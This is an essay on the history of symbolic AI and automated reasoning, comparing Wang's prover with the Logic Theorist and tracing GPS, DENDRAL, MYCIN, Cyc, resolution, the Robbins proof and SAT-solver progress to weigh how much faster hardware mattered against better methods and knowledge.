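Wang wrote his program at IBM's laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York, in the summer of 1958 and published the results in 1960 as *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*. The program wrote each problem as a line with a left side and a right side. A line holds if, whenever everything on the left is true, at least one thing on the right is true. The program removed the first connective in the line with a fixed rule. For example, a formula with "not" in front moves to the other side and loses its "not", and a formula on the right joined by "or" splits into two separate formulas.

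His proof of theorem 2.45, ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p, goes like this:

| Step | Left side | Right side | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ¬(p ∨ q) | ¬p | The main "if … then" becomes the division between the sides |
| 1 | (empty) | ¬p, p ∨ q | Moves ¬(p ∨ q) across and drops its "not" |
| 2 | p | p ∨ q | Moves ¬p across and drops its "not" |
| 3 | p | p, q | Splits the "or" |

Only letters remain, and p is on both sides, so the line holds and the theorem is proved. Some rules, such as the one for an "or" on the left, produce two lines instead of one, and the program must check both.

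The program never needs to back up and try something else, because the rule for each connective is fixed and the new lines hold exactly when the old one did. Every step removes a connective, so the process must end. If it ends with a line that has no letter on both sides, the formula is not a theorem, and making the left-hand letters true and the right-hand ones false gives a counterexample. The Logic Theorist had no way to discover that a formula was not a theorem, so it would keep looking for a proof until it ran out of time or space.

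| Task | Logic Theorist on the JOHNNIAC | Wang's program on the IBM 704 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2.45 | Proved in 12 minutes | Proved in about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | Gave up after 23 minutes | Proved in about 6 seconds |
| The 52 theorems | Proved 38 | Proved all 52 in under 5 minutes |

Wang's times include reading the cards and printing the proofs, which took up about twelve-thirteenths of the total. Without them, the 52 theorems took less than half a minute and theorem 2.45 took less than a quarter of a second. The whole list of about 220 theorems and axioms from the first five chapters took 37 minutes with full printing, of which less than three minutes was calculation.

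### How much was the machine?

Very little of this came from a faster computer. The JOHNNIAC was probably somewhat slower than the 704 in 1957, perhaps by a factor of two. The programming language made a bigger difference. Newell, Shaw and Simon had invented a language, IPL, to handle lists of symbols, and the computer had to interpret each IPL instruction as the program ran, whereas Wang's program moved symbols between fixed memory addresses. Interpreting might have slowed the Logic Theorist by a factor of 100, at a pessimistic guess.

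The Logic Theorist took 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45, which is 2,880 times the faster program's quarter of a second. Dividing by 2 for the difference in hardware and by 100 for the difference in programming language leaves a factor of about 14 for the method. No such ratio can be calculated for the 14 theorems that the Logic Theorist failed to prove.

Memory use makes the case against the Logic Theorist's method clearer. Wang's program proved every theorem from scratch, so it had no list of earlier theorems to store, and it kept at most one line waiting to be proved for each level of the proof. His most extreme example, theorem 6.6 in his numbering, has 13 "if and only if" signs and a full proof of about 16,000 lines, but the program never stored more than 13 waiting lines. At one word per symbol, those lines take 936 words. With about 1,000 words for the program and 216 for the line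 in progress, the total is about 2,150 words, roughly half of the JOHNNIAC's core memory.

So a program like Wang's would probably have fitted on the JOHNNIAC and proved all 52 theorems there in minutes. This is a clear hardware overhang, in the sense of the first section. Wang took the main idea from logicians, chiefly Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen, who had published it in the 1930s.

### What was each side trying to do?

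Wang expected people to object that the comparison was unfair, but he said it revealed a "fundamental inadequacy" in his rivals' approach.

They wanted to study how people solve problems, not to build the best theorem prover, so a method that no person would use wouldn't have served their purpose, however fast it ran. *The Logic Theory Machine*, their 1956 description of the program, contrasted its heuristics, which resembled those of human problem-solvers, with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily used. According to Popular Science, they drew on the mathematician George Pólya's teaching about how people discover proofs. Simon later wrote, in a passage that History of Information quotes, that they picked *Principia* mainly because a copy happened to be on his bookshelf, and that they had no intention of contributing to symbolic logic. They later built the General Problem Solver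 on the same ideas.

But Newell, Shaw and Simon also wrongly claimed that automatic procedures would need thousands of years to produce a proof of theorem 2.45 of the kind in *Principia*. They based this estimate on a procedure they nicknamed the British Museum algorithm, which generated every possible proof outwards from the axioms. They granted that a truth table, which tries every combination of true and false for the letters (four combinations for 2.45), can settle whether a formula is a theorem, but they set truth tables aside because these don't produce that kind of proof. Wang replied that it was "hardly just" to show the superiority of heuristics by comparing them with such an inefficient algorithm.

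They could fairly have said that Wang's proofs weren't *Principia* proofs either. A *Principia* proof runs from the axioms by substitution and detachment, and finding one is harder than taking a formula apart. Wang couldn't see why his proofs were any less acceptable. Logicians can also translate such proofs into axiomatic ones mechanically, so the program could have produced *Principia* proofs without any heuristic search, though they might have been enormously longer and impractical to read.

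Wang did agree that partial strategies would be worth having where no efficient general algorithm exists, such as in number theory and the full predicate calculus (logic with "all" and "some"). But he thought researchers should wait until they reached such problems before using these strategies.

### Where Wang's method runs out

Wang's method still suffers from combinatorial explosion. A formula with k connectives can need up to 2^(k+1) − 1 lines, so every extra connective can double the work. The 16,000-line proof, for a theorem with 13 "if and only if" signs, took the 704 just under 30 minutes without printing. With 25 signs, the same method would need about 67 million lines and some 85 days. A machine a thousand times faster would finish that in two hours, but about ten more connectives could bring the time back to 85 days. A truth table would have settled the 13-sign theorem in eight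 rows, because the theorem has only three different letters, and Wang himself said that better tests existed for long formulas.

None of this mattered for *Principia*, where the longest theorem of this kind has only 36 symbols. The theorems with "all" and "some" were easy too. Wang was surprised to find that they all fall in a part of the predicate calculus where a procedure like his always finishes. An incomplete version of his program for that part proved about 85% of more than 150 theorems in about an hour. So *Principia* was a poor test of whether AI needed heuristics. Its theorems were easier than they looked, and of the two programs, only Wang's used a method that took advantage of this.

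He also ran into a problem that neither speed nor his proof method could solve. He had a program generate formulas and keep the interesting theorems, using a few crude rules to discard trivial ones. It tested about 14,000 formulas an hour and stored about 1,000 theorems, far too many for him to analyse. A full run would have covered half a million formulas in 40 hours, and about one in 14 would have been a theorem. The 704 was fast enough, but he lacked a good definition of a trivial theorem.

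### Would more searching have helped?

Wang's experiment shows that a better method existed, but not how far the Logic Theorist's own method could have gone with more computing. O'Rorke tested this in the 1980s while comparing ways for a program to learn from its proofs. He rewrote the Logic Theorist in modern languages and ran it on 92 theorems from *Principia*, with a limit of 15 subproblems per theorem in one set of runs and 200 in another. He also compared a version that had only the five axioms with one that could use every earlier theorem, as the original did.

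| Formulas available | Proved with 15 subproblems | Proved with 200 subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| Five axioms only | 26 of 92 | 35 of 92 |
| Axioms and all earlier theorems | 71 of 92 | 84 of 92 |

Thirteen times as much searching resolved 13 of the 21 failures, which is good evidence that limits on time and memory accounted for many of the failures in 1957. But using earlier theorems helped far more than extra search. The program proved twice as many theorems with 15 subproblems and the earlier theorems as it did with 200 subproblems and the axioms alone.

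Other figures from O'Rorke help explain why search helped at all. On the theorems it solved, one version of the program generated about 31 new subproblems for each one it worked on, which is close to the branching factor of chess. At that rate, a thousandfold faster computer can search only two steps deeper. Two steps is a lot for these theorems, because Whitehead and Russell had arranged them so that each follows easily from the ones before. The average proof in the 200-subproblem runs was less than one step long, because many theorems were special cases of earlier ones. The same speed-up would have helped very little with theorems ten steps from anything on the list.

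More searching also made up for poorer learning. O'Rorke's third version stored the most general theorem that each proof could support, while the original stored only the theorem as stated. When each could work on 15 subproblems, the third version beat the one with the original learning method by 74 to 71. At 200 subproblems they tied on 84, because the version with the original method could rederive the theorems it had not stored.

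Segre, Elkan and Russell (1991) criticised the design of this and several similar experiments in *A Critical Look at Experimental Evaluations of EBL* (explanation-based learning, O'Rorke's third version). They objected that the time per subproblem isn't constant, because the program checks each new subproblem against its whole, growing list. The step from 15 to 200 therefore doesn't translate directly into a computer 13 times faster. They also called the program's architecture "quirky". In addition, the original program would only chain between formulas whose main connective was "if … then". O'Rorke dropped this restriction, so his program was not quite the one from 1957.

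### The old code on a laptop

Shrager, who studied under Newell and Simon in the 1980s, came closer to the original program. He wrote an interpreter for IPL-V, the version of the language that its inventors released to the public, and used it to run a listing of the Logic Theorist that RAND had published in 1963. He and several others had copied the code from the report by hand, and more than 99% of it is original. He fixed the last serious bug only after comparing his interpreter with a deck of Simon's punched cards from 1962.

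The program attempted 23 theorems and proved 16. Shrager limited each attempt to 20,000 cycles (steps of the IPL machine). The limit stops the program from starting a new subproblem but doesn't interrupt one already under way. The proof of theorem 2.01 took 5,579 cycles. The complete run took about 574,000 cycles and a few seconds on a laptop, and Shrager thinks it would have taken hours on the JOHNNIAC.

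He calls the result consistent with the program's historical behaviour, which is fair, but it doesn't repeat the 1957 experiment. The 23 theorems come from three chapters and aren't the original 52, and the program had changed too. For *The Logic Theory Machine* (1963), the RAND report with the listing, Stefferud rewrote it for teaching and added a way to replace parts of an expression. That probably explains why the 1963 program proved theorem 2.13, which O'Rorke says the method can't prove. The proof requires replacing ¬p with ¬¬¬p inside a formula.

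One of the seven failures, theorem 2.21, ¬p → (p → q), is odd because the program had just proved 2.20, p → (p ∨ q). Substituting ¬p for p in 2.20 and applying the definition of implication gives 2.21, and the same two steps prove 2.01. More computing time probably wouldn't have helped. Some rule may have stopped the program from trying 2.20, or there may still be a mistake in the code or the interpreter. Shrager doesn't give a reason.

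David Moews worked from the earlier 1956 description, which Newell and Simon had written in pseudocode for an imaginary machine. Nobody had run that program except by hand. Moews wrote a Python interpreter for the pseudocode and got the program working. It has a little over 400 lines, compared with nearly 3,000 for the 1963 version, mostly because it relied on human common sense for details that Shaw later had to spell out for a real computer.

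Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives the original code much more time and counts the theorems it proves. Shrager reports only runs with the 20,000-cycle limit. Raising that limit a thousandfold for the seven failures would mean at most about 140 million cycles, which should take his laptop less than an hour. The program also has limits of 50 subproblems and 50 substitutions for each theorem, so anyone who tries this will have to raise those too.

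## Why did AI turn from general methods to hand-coded knowledge?

The Logic Theorist could work only on logic. Its successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS), kept the facts about a subject separate from the part of the program that searched, so in principle it could take on any problem that anyone could write as states and operators. Newell and Simon (1958) set out the plan in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. Fifteen years later, much of the field was instead asking chemists and doctors what they knew and typing it into programs. Supporters of this approach thought that general programs failed because they contained almost no knowledge, and that neither faster computers nor better search would make up for that lack.

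### What the General Problem Solver could do

GPS used means–ends analysis. In one of its test problems, a monkey stands at the door of a room, a box is by the window, and bananas hang out of reach from the middle of the ceiling. The monkey can walk, push the box, climb onto it and grab the bananas. Besides this description, GPS needs a hand-written table of what each action changes.

1. The monkey has no bananas. Grabbing would fix that, but the box must be under the bananas and the monkey must be on it.
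2. The box is in the wrong place. Pushing would fix that, but the monkey must be beside it.
3. The monkey is in the wrong place. Walking fixes that and has no conditions, so the monkey walks to the window.
4. The monkey can now push the box, climb up and grab the bananas.

The order matters. If GPS had dealt with the monkey's height first, the monkey would have climbed the box by the window and then had to get down to push it. The person who set the problem also ranked the differences by difficulty, and so did some of the problem-solving before the program started.

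The version of GPS that Newell (1963) documented in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* handled logic and a river-crossing puzzle. Extending it to more kinds of problem meant changing how it represented them, which Ernst and Newell (1967) took up in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*. By the end of the 1960s, GPS had solved 11 kinds of problem, including simple integrals, the Tower of Hanoi and the monkey-and-bananas puzzle.

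Most of these problems were tiny. In the river-crossing puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross in a two-seat boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank that has any missionaries. The shortest solution takes 11 crossings. On the sixth, one missionary and one cannibal have to row back, which undoes progress for a program designed to reduce the number of people left behind. The puzzle has only 16 reachable positions, though, so a program that tried every legal crossing and kept a record of the positions it had reached would have finished quickly even on the JOHNNIAC, without analyzing differences.

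### Weak methods

Newell later explained why a program like GPS should be feeble. In an article on ill-structured problems, he treated every AI method as an improvement on generate-and-test, and he wanted to know how a method's generality (the range of problems it applies to) relates to its power (how efficiently it solves them), according to *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*. The methods differ in how much a person must supply before they can run:

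| Method | What somebody has to supply |
|---|---|
| Generate-and-test | A source of candidates and a test for a solution |
| Hill climbing | The same, plus a way to tell which of two candidates is better |
| Means–ends analysis | A goal, operators, and a table of which operator reduces which difference |
| The formula for a linear equation | A linear equation |

A general method assumes very little about a problem, so it works on nearly everything but has little information to guide its search. Simon used to illustrate this with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A computer trying a billion combinations a second would need about 3,000 years to try all 10^20. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, a thief needs at most 1,000 tries, but the click is a fact about that particular safe that no general method can supply.

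Theorem proving also led researchers to doubt general methods. In 1965 Alan Robinson published resolution, a single rule of inference that covers all of the predicate calculus, and many researchers thought they had a general-purpose reasoning engine. Newell (1981) recalled in *The Knowledge Level* that within about five years it was clear that resolution could not prove theorems that people find hard, or plan a robot's actions. The slogan became "uniform procedures will not work". Newell thought some people went too far in deciding that logic itself was bad for AI.

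### DENDRAL

In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted a scientific problem he could use to study how people form hypotheses. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested working out the structure of molecules. Lederberg was involved in NASA's search for life on Mars and wanted a way to identify compounds that were not in any reference library on Earth.

The DENDRAL program worked from mass spectra. A mass spectrometer breaks up molecules and sorts the pieces by weight. For example, 3-octanone weighs 128 units. It is a ketone, meaning it has a carbon–oxygen pair between two chains. The pair weighs 28, and the chains weigh 29 and 71. The molecule tends to break on one side of the pair or the other, leaving pieces of 29 + 28 = 57 and 71 + 28 = 99. Those add up to 156, 28 more than the whole molecule, because both pieces include the pair. So if DENDRAL found two peaks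 that added up to 28 more than the molecule's weight, it had evidence of a ketone and of the weights of both chains.

The formula of 3-octanone allows 698 structures, but the chain weights alone reduce these to eight candidates, because the chain weighing 29 has only one possible arrangement and the chain weighing 71 has eight. DENDRAL's full set of ketone rules left four, and the program ranked the right one first.

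The program had three stages. A planner used rules like this to decide which pieces the molecule contained, a generator built every structure that fitted the plan, and a predictor worked out the spectrum each structure would produce and ranked the structures. This is generate-and-test, with most of the chemical knowledge applied before generation. At first, the rules came mainly from almost daily sessions between Bruce Buchanan, who worked on the project, and the chemist Alan Duffield. Later the group wrote a program that derived planning rules from the theory of mass spectrometry.

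Amines, which contain nitrogen, were harder, so the group added data from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which shows how many carbon atoms are at the end of a chain:

| Amine | Possible structures | Left by mass spectrum | Left with NMR as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di-n-butyl | 211 | 24 | 1 |
| Tri-n-pentyl | 124,906 | 40 | 1 |
| Bis-2-ethylhexyl | 321,988 | 2,340 | 24 |
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecyl | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 |

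These problems took about half a second each. The ketones, which the group had tackled earlier with weaker rules, took a few minutes. Lindsay, Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg (1993) report in *DENDRAL* that the program ran in 16K words of memory, about 74 kilobytes, on a PDP-6, the PDP-10's predecessor.

A faster machine could have replaced the planner's rules for molecules the size of the last amine. Suppose that building one structure and predicting its spectrum took a PDP-10 one second. Trying all 14.7 million candidates would have taken 170 days, while the 2026 laptop would need about a minute. But the number of amines grows about 2.6-fold with each extra carbon atom, so the laptop's 250,000-fold advantage adds only 13 carbons. More speed also would not have identified the amine from its mass spectrum, which did not contain enough information to pick out one structure. Human experts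 did no better with that spectrum, and it took a second instrument to settle the matter.

### The knowledge principle

When DENDRAL began, most AI researchers thought that intelligence came mainly from reasoning power. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum attributed DENDRAL's power largely to the chemical knowledge that controlled its search. Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat, a younger Stanford researcher, later turned this idea into the knowledge principle, which holds that a program performs at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". According to Lindsay and colleagues, a program with such knowledge needs only a simple inference method.

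DENDRAL supports the principle on a narrow task, though it was used less than its reputation suggests. Its builders compared it with graduate students who had only a formula and a mass spectrum. *Dendral and Meta-Dendral*, a sceptical retrospective, objects that chemists never work that way, because they know where a sample came from and how it was isolated. It also reports that a search for published uses of CONGEN, the project's later structure generator, found only about eight. Working out structures was the fun part of the job, and a typical graduate student in the field met three or four new compounds a year.

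### MYCIN

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, had a better test. It used about 500 rules to recommend antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. One rule was roughly that if the infection is in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is evidence of strength 0.7 that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

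The program worked backwards, as the Logic Theorist did. It found every rule that could identify the organism, then tried to establish each rule's conditions from other rules or by asking the doctor. When two rules supported the same conclusion, it combined their strengths x and y as x + y(1 − x), so 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82. Little of this needed a fast computer. If checking a rule took 10,000 instructions, a PDP-10 could check all 500 rules in about 12 seconds.

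In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a blind trial of MYCIN in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing the source of each one. They rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. MYCIN effectively tied with the best of the five, with 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 to the specialist's 50. That was remarkable for a program with 500 rules and a search method that Newell and Simon could have written in 1956.

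Hospitals never adopted it. A consultation meant half an hour or so of typing, on a computer that most wards did not have.

In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1982) doubted that the turn to hand-coded knowledge amounted to a new paradigm. He observed that most knowledge-based programs still used heuristic search, and that those that didn't were solving problems that were very easy relative to the knowledge people had put in. He distinguished searching through possible solutions, which can grow explosively, from searching memory for relevant knowledge, which need not, because people can organise the memory in advance. An intelligent program needs both. DENDRAL combined the two, while MYCIN needed little search because its problems were easy relative to its knowledge.

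### Where the rules ran out

McCarthy pointed out that MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would have died of dehydration, for which MYCIN had no rule. Lenat's example was a skin-disease program that might diagnose measles when given a description of a rusty car. Researchers called this brittleness, and running the programs faster would not have fixed it.

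Hand-coded rules were also hard to maintain. Digital Equipment Corporation saved millions of dollars a year with XCON, a program that checked that customers' orders included all the parts they needed. By 1987 XCON had more than 6,000 rules, and about half of them changed every year as the products did, or about a dozen every working day.

Extracting rules from experts was difficult, a problem Feigenbaum called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. His group tried to avoid it with Meta-DENDRAL, which derived rules from spectra of known compounds. According to *Dendral and Meta-Dendral*, the rules applied to narrow families of molecules and were mostly too weak to tell candidates apart.

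### AM and Eurisko

Lenat's answer was a program that would discover things for itself. His 1976 doctoral program, AM, began with about 100 concepts from elementary set theory and some 250 heuristics for altering concepts and judging which were interesting. In about an hour of processor time on a PDP-10, it arrived at counting numbers, multiplication, primes and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. After that, it produced little of interest.

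At first Lenat blamed the heuristics, which suited sets better than numbers. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown gave a different explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language built around lists, and made new concepts by small edits to the code. One definition held that two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are equal. Without the condition about first items, the definition is true of any two lists of the same length, which is close to the idea of number. Lisp and elementary mathematics are so close that random small edits often produced something meaningful, which means much of the knowledge that made AM look clever was in Lisp itself.

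AM's successor, Eurisko, applied the same method to its own heuristics. In AM's style of code, the heuristics were long and nearly every small edit produced nonsense, so Lenat had to invent a new way of writing them in which small edits again gave meaningful results.

How much a faster computer would have helped depends on whether the program could recognise progress before it reached a discovery. Suppose a discovery takes six good edits in a row, and one edit in a thousand is good. A program that can recognise each good edit as it happens needs about 6,000 tries, while one that can recognise only the finished discovery needs about 10^18. AM was supposed to recognise progress by judging how interesting its results were, but it did this badly outside simple mathematics. Wang had met the same problem in 1958, when he couldn't define a trivial theorem.

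Eurisko did best where it had a reliable signal of whether its ideas worked. In 1981 Lenat won a national tournament for *Traveller*, a naval war game set in space, with a fleet that Eurisko had helped design by fighting simulated battles overnight on Xerox's computers. More computing allowed more battles, which led to a better fleet. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982. He gave himself about 60% of the credit.

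### Cyc

Lenat decided that programs would not learn much until they had a large stock of common-sense knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc to write that knowledge down by hand. It would include facts like "people stay dead once they die" and "a glass of milk should be carried upright." In 1986 he estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules.

According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 obituary for the project, Cyc had reached about 30 million assertions after four decades and had taken about $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The number of assertions is more than a hundred times Lenat's early figure, though the two counts don't measure quite the same thing. Liu judged that the project had failed, with no sign of the point at which Cyc would start learning by itself. Cyc did find some paying customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to find patients for medical studies.

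In a 2023 paper, published the year Lenat died, he and Gary Marcus argued that Cyc could show every step of its reasoning, which language models could not reliably do, and proposed combining the two. This is a reasonable argument for Cyc as a component but a weak defence of the original plan, because by then language models were answering a far wider range of everyday questions than Cyc without anyone having typed in the answers.

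According to the same paper, Cyc had acquired more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, each fast on one kind of question, and its engineers had switched off the most general theorem prover because it so seldom helped. Decades of hardware improvement had not removed Newell's trade-off.

### Was knowledge a separate problem from computing power?

A faster machine would have let GPS search only a few steps further, and somebody would still have had to write its table of differences. MYCIN and XCON already ran fast enough. Cyc would have reasoned faster, but it mainly needed people's labor. Its 30 million assertions took 2,000 person-years, which is 15,000 per person per year, or about 60 every working day, and a faster processor would not have raised that rate. For these programs, the view that AI lacked knowledge holds up well against Moravec's view that it lacked computing power.

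But it assumes that knowledge has to come from people typing, which was true in 1975 but later stopped being true. Lenat expected Cyc to begin learning mostly by reading in the mid-1990s. Language models eventually did pick up broad knowledge from text, and training them is mostly arithmetic. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 operations. At one operation per instruction, a 1 MIPS machine of the kind AI researchers used in the 1980s would have needed about ten billion years.

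## What did faster computers do for automatic theorem provers?

A theorem prover needs far less outside knowledge than a program like MYCIN, because the axioms contain everything a proof depends on. The difficulty is the search, and Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion in theorem proving was cancelling out the gains from faster computers. Researchers have had fifty years of faster computers since then, and in some areas they have kept the old programs and run them against new ones, so there is more evidence here than for most early AI.

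### How resolution finds a proof

Alan Robinson's resolution rule works on clauses, which are lists of statements joined by "or". The program adds the denial of whatever it wants to prove and looks for a contradiction. To prove that 3 divides 12, it might start with these four clauses:

1. 3 divides 6.
2. 6 divides 12.
3. x doesn't divide y, or y doesn't divide z, or x divides z.
4. 3 doesn't divide 12 (the denial).

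Resolution takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation, removes the statement and its negation, and joins whatever is left. If the statements contain variables, the program picks the most general values that make them match. In this proof, "x divides z" in clause 3 matches clause 4 if x is 3 and z is 12. That leaves "3 doesn't divide y, or y doesn't divide 12". Setting y to 6 lets clause 1 remove the first half, which leaves "6 doesn't divide 12". Clause 2 contradicts this, so the proof is complete.

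Resolution's matching step was an advance because it finds values for the variables as the proof proceeds, while earlier programs had to guess values and then test whether the guesses gave a contradiction.

But the rule doesn't specify which clauses to combine. Clause 3 also resolves with itself, giving a version for a chain of four numbers, then one for five, and so on forever. The axioms for equality include a clause of the same shape (if x = y and y = z, then x = z), so the same trouble arises in any problem with equations. Bachmair and Ganzinger (1998), in *Equational Reasoning in Saturation-Based Theorem Proving*, call resolution "extremely prolific" when applied to these axioms.

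Suppose a program starts with 100 clauses, a tenth of all pairs resolve, and in each round it resolves every pair it can. It has about 600 clauses after one round, 18,000 after two, 16 million after three and 13 trillion after four. At 100 bytes a clause, a PDP-10 with 1.2 megabytes runs out of memory during the second round. The 2026 laptop has 13,000 times as much memory and runs out during the fourth. The growth is faster than exponential because each round roughly squares the number of clauses.

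### Throwing clauses away

Most of the work on resolution since 1965 has gone into producing fewer clauses and deleting more of them. In 1969 Larry Wos and George Robinson, not the Robinson who invented resolution, introduced paramodulation, which replaces equals by equals. From a = b and f(a) = c, it derives f(b) = c in one step, while plain resolution needs several steps using the equality axioms.

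Bachmair and Ganzinger point out that this did not help much by itself. Unrestricted paramodulation can replace any part of any formula and use an equation in either direction. Used backwards, x + 0 = x turns x into x + 0, then (x + 0) + 0, and so on. It was more effective to use such equations only in the simplifying direction and to delete the longer formula after replacing it. According to Bachmair and Ganzinger, the most successful provers spend most of their effort simplifying and apply the rules that create new clauses sparingly.

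### Eight days on the Robbins problem

In the 1930s Herbert Robbins conjectured that three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Writing + for "or" and n for "not", they are

x + y = y + x

(x + y) + z = x + (y + z)

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Checking that "or" and "not" obey all three equations is easy. Nobody could show that the equations imply all the other laws, although the logician Alfred Tarski and his students tried. From 1979 Steve Winker worked on the problem with the theorem provers at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. He proved, partly by hand, that it would be enough to find two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C).

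In 1996 EQP, a prover William McCune wrote at Argonne, settled the conjecture by deriving that condition from Robbins's equations. The run took about eight days on one processor of an IBM RS/6000 workstation and used about 30 megabytes of memory.

Several features of EQP kept the search small:

- It treated all the ways of ordering and grouping a sum as the same formula. A sum of five different terms can be written in 1,680 ways and a sum of eight in about 17 million, so this removed an enormous number of duplicates.
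- It restricted which parts of an equation it could replace, and ignored some of the possible matches between sums.
- It threw away every equation above a set length, even though the proof might have needed one.
- It alternated between working on the shortest equation waiting and the oldest, so that it neither ignored long equations nor drowned in them.

These are all general methods for equations and don't depend on facts about Robbins algebras, although McCune still had to choose the length limit and the other settings. He had been comparing such choices on a set of standard theorems, as he describes in *33 Basic Test Problems* (McCune 1997), which he finished while the Robbins problem was still open.

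The faster computer also mattered. If the workstation ran at about 100 MIPS, which is a guess, a 1 MIPS machine of the 1980s would have needed more than two years to find the proof. A PDP-10 would have needed five and a half years, and it had only a twenty-fifth of the memory. One core of the 2026 laptop would take about two hours. So the proof was impractical in 1975 even with EQP's methods, and was only just becoming practical when McCune found it.

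But no plausible computer could have made up for the missing methods. Bachmair and Ganzinger credit the proof partly to clever engineering and heuristics, but even more to theoretical research into paramodulation and related methods. They had an interest in saying this because they did much of that research themselves, but the number of duplicate sums supports their claim. Winker also made an important contribution by giving the program an easier target.

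A prover's settings can greatly affect how long it takes to find a proof. In a recent collaborative project on equational theories, participants used Prover9, a later prover by McCune, to find a proof, and the search took several hours. According to *ATPs usage*, a draft from the project, better options cut the time to 0.2 seconds. If "several hours" means three, that is a 54,000-fold speedup with the same program. Good options are easier to choose after seeing a proof, though, so the figure probably overstates what a skilled user could have gained in advance.

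### Satisfiability: from elimination to backtracking

The propositional logic in *Principia*'s early chapters, which Wang's program handled so easily, has no "all" or "some". Proving a theorem there amounts to showing that no assignment of true and false to its variables makes its denial true. The general problem of deciding whether some assignment makes every clause in a set true is called satisfiability, or SAT. Engineers now use SAT solvers to check designs for chips and software.

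In 1960 the logicians Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published a procedure that eliminates one variable at a time. To eliminate p, the program combines every clause containing p with every clause containing "not p", keeps the results and discards the originals. Their best example was a formula on which an earlier program, by Paul Gilmore, had run for 21 minutes on an IBM 704, carrying out roughly 50 million instructions, without finding an answer. Davis and Putnam solved it by hand with their procedure in 30 minutes.

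Elimination uses a lot of memory. If p appears in ten clauses and "not p" in ten others, the procedure can replace those 20 clauses with 100, and eliminating the next variable can multiply them again. Two years later Davis, Logemann and Loveland, in *A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving*, described a version for the IBM 704 that splits the problem instead. It assumes p is true and works on what remains. If that fails, it goes back and assumes p is false. The program needs only one case in fast memory at a time.

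Memory was still limited. Davis and colleagues found that the success of some runs depended on how they had shuffled the punched cards, because the order of the clauses determined which variable the program split on, and a bad choice could exhaust the fast memory.

The 1962 method also uses unit propagation. If every statement in a clause but one is already false, the last must be true, and setting it may force others. But the method still searches a tree in which each guess can double the work, and it saves memory by keeping no record of why each branch failed.

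### Learning from a contradiction

In 1996 João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah published a solver called Grasp that remembered. Suppose a problem contains, among many others, these two clauses:

- not a, or not d, or e
- not a, or not d, or not e

A solver guesses that a, b, c and d are true, in that order. The first clause then forces e to be true, and the second forces it to be false. The 1962 method goes back and tries d as false. If that also fails, it changes c, tries d as true again and reaches the same contradiction, which it later repeats after changing b. With 20 irrelevant variables between a and d, it could reach that contradiction about a million times.

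A solver with clause learning goes through these steps instead:

1. It traces which guesses led to the contradiction and finds that b and c had nothing to do with it.
2. It resolves the two clauses on e, which gives a new clause, "not a, or not d".
3. It adds this clause to the problem.
4. It jumps back past c and b to the point where it had guessed only a. The new clause immediately forces d to be false.

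The solver derives the new clause with the resolution rule, without the variables. It applies the rule only where a guess has failed, so it produces a small fraction of the clauses that a resolution prover would accumulate. Learned clauses still fill memory over a long run, so modern solvers regularly delete those that look least useful. According to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a 2023 survey, proofs that reuse learned clauses can be exponentially shorter than those that plain backtracking produces.

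Chaff, a solver from 2001, made each step faster. A solver that checks every clause after every guess spends most of its time doing so, so Chaff watches only two statements in each clause. While neither is false, the clause can't force the value of any statement, and Chaff skips it. Its designers also arranged the data to suit the processor's memory, which makes it hard to say whether the speedup came from the algorithm or the hardware.

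### The SAT time-leap comparison

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new solvers on old and new computers. The old machine had a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one, bought in 2019, had a 3 GHz Xeon. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 machine | Solved on 2019 machine |
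|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

On average, the old solvers solved 53 problems on the old machine and 80 on the new one, while the new solvers solved 94 and 191. So new software on a 20-year-old computer did slightly better than 20-year-old software on a new computer. The two combinations tie at 124 if each is credited with every problem that at least one of its solvers solved.

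The two kinds of progress also multiply each other's effects. On average, the faster machine let the old solvers solve 27 more problems and the new ones 97 more. Lighthill's claim about theorem proving holds fairly well for the old methods but badly for the new ones.

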